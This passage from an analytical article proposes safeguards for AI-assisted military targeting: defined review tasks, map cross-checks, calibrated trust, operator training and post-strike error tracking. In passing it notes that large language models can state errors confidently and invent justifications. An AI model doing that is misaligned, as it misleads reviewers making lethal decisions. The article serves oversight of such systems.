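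A rule requiring a minimum review for strikes that are hard to reverse needs to define that category, because every death is irreversible. It might sensibly cover strikes that could kill many civilians or widen the war. The rule should require specific tasks, such as finding an image from the past month and searching public records for the building's current use, because reviewers could let a required 20 minutes pass without checking anything. If the newest image were two years old, the strike would have to wait for a newer one, which for most fixed targets would mean moving it to a later day's plan.

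Some checks could take almost no time. Several targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review, according to NDTV. If it flagged a tenth of the 300 buildings and each took half an hour to resolve, the staff would spend another 15 hours. Minab is good evidence for this proposal because public sources showed the school. The comparison would be less useful against an enemy who hides a headquarters in a building that the map labels as a clinic.

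### Knowing when to question the software

In a November 2026 analysis for The Washington Institute, Brennan argued that analysts must know when to question machine recommendations, or risk harmful operational and strategic consequences. To do this, a staff needs to know which warning signs to look for. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers some, and groups the limits of decision-support software under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

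Scope concerns whether the software suits the task. AI is prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from its training data. Predictions based on physical laws, such as a missile's path, are also much more reliable than predictions about people, such as what they are doing inside a building. This is a reason to review the building more carefully, even apart from the extra time available. The data may also be scarce, or skewed by deception and sensor placement. As for interaction, large language models can state errors confidently and invent justifications for them, and an organisation may rush or understaff a decision because it overestimates the software.

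An analyst should therefore be most suspicious when the software is working somewhere new, inferring intentions, or relying on a single kind of sensor. Questioning one target in ten for half an hour each would take 15 hours, the same as the map check. But general advice to be sceptical isn't enough, and may have led the trainee officers in the Australian experiment to ignore correct labels too.

People need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the software is right. If it marks 200 targets as 90% certain, about 20 should be wrong. If 50 are wrong, a score of 90% means 75%, and reviewers should learn to read it that way. CSET recommends thorough training for operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of units. Commanders would also set the time, place and context in which their staff may use the software. These measures take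 days away from other training but don't make a strike take longer. The Patriot crews of 2003, who were trained by rote, show why training matters, though nobody has measured how much a better course would have helped. CSET's earlier summary, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. A general who has seen the software mistake a barn for a launcher may be more willing to give reviewers the time they ask for.

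Australian officers face the same problem with less published guidance. An article for The Cove offers five draft procedures for units that have seconds to authorise a target, as an invitation to write the procedures that formal doctrine still lacks.

### Checking after each strike

Calculating how often the software is right requires finding out what the strikes hit. The air tasking cycle already ends with an assessment of each mission's effects, so also checking whether the target was what the staff believed it to be would be a modest change. At 340 strikes a day and 20 minutes per strike, a first assessment would occupy about ten people on 12-hour shifts. It would not delay strikes in progress, but it would need drones and satellites that are also used to search for new targets.

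Overhead images can confirm that a building collapsed, but finding out who was inside may take weeks and require witnesses or local records. The staff could investigate this for a random sample of strikes and for every credible report of civilian deaths. The investigators should come from outside the targeting team and should not rely on the models that found the target.

CSET proposes that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record software flaws, users' mistakes and the harm they cause, as the services already do for other mishaps. For these records to affect the next strike, the commander should decide beforehand what error rate would slow the campaign. For example, if the staff found that three of the last 100 targets had been misidentified, the commander might halve the daily target list until they knew why. The department would first have to rebuild some of its lost capacity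 to study civilian harm.
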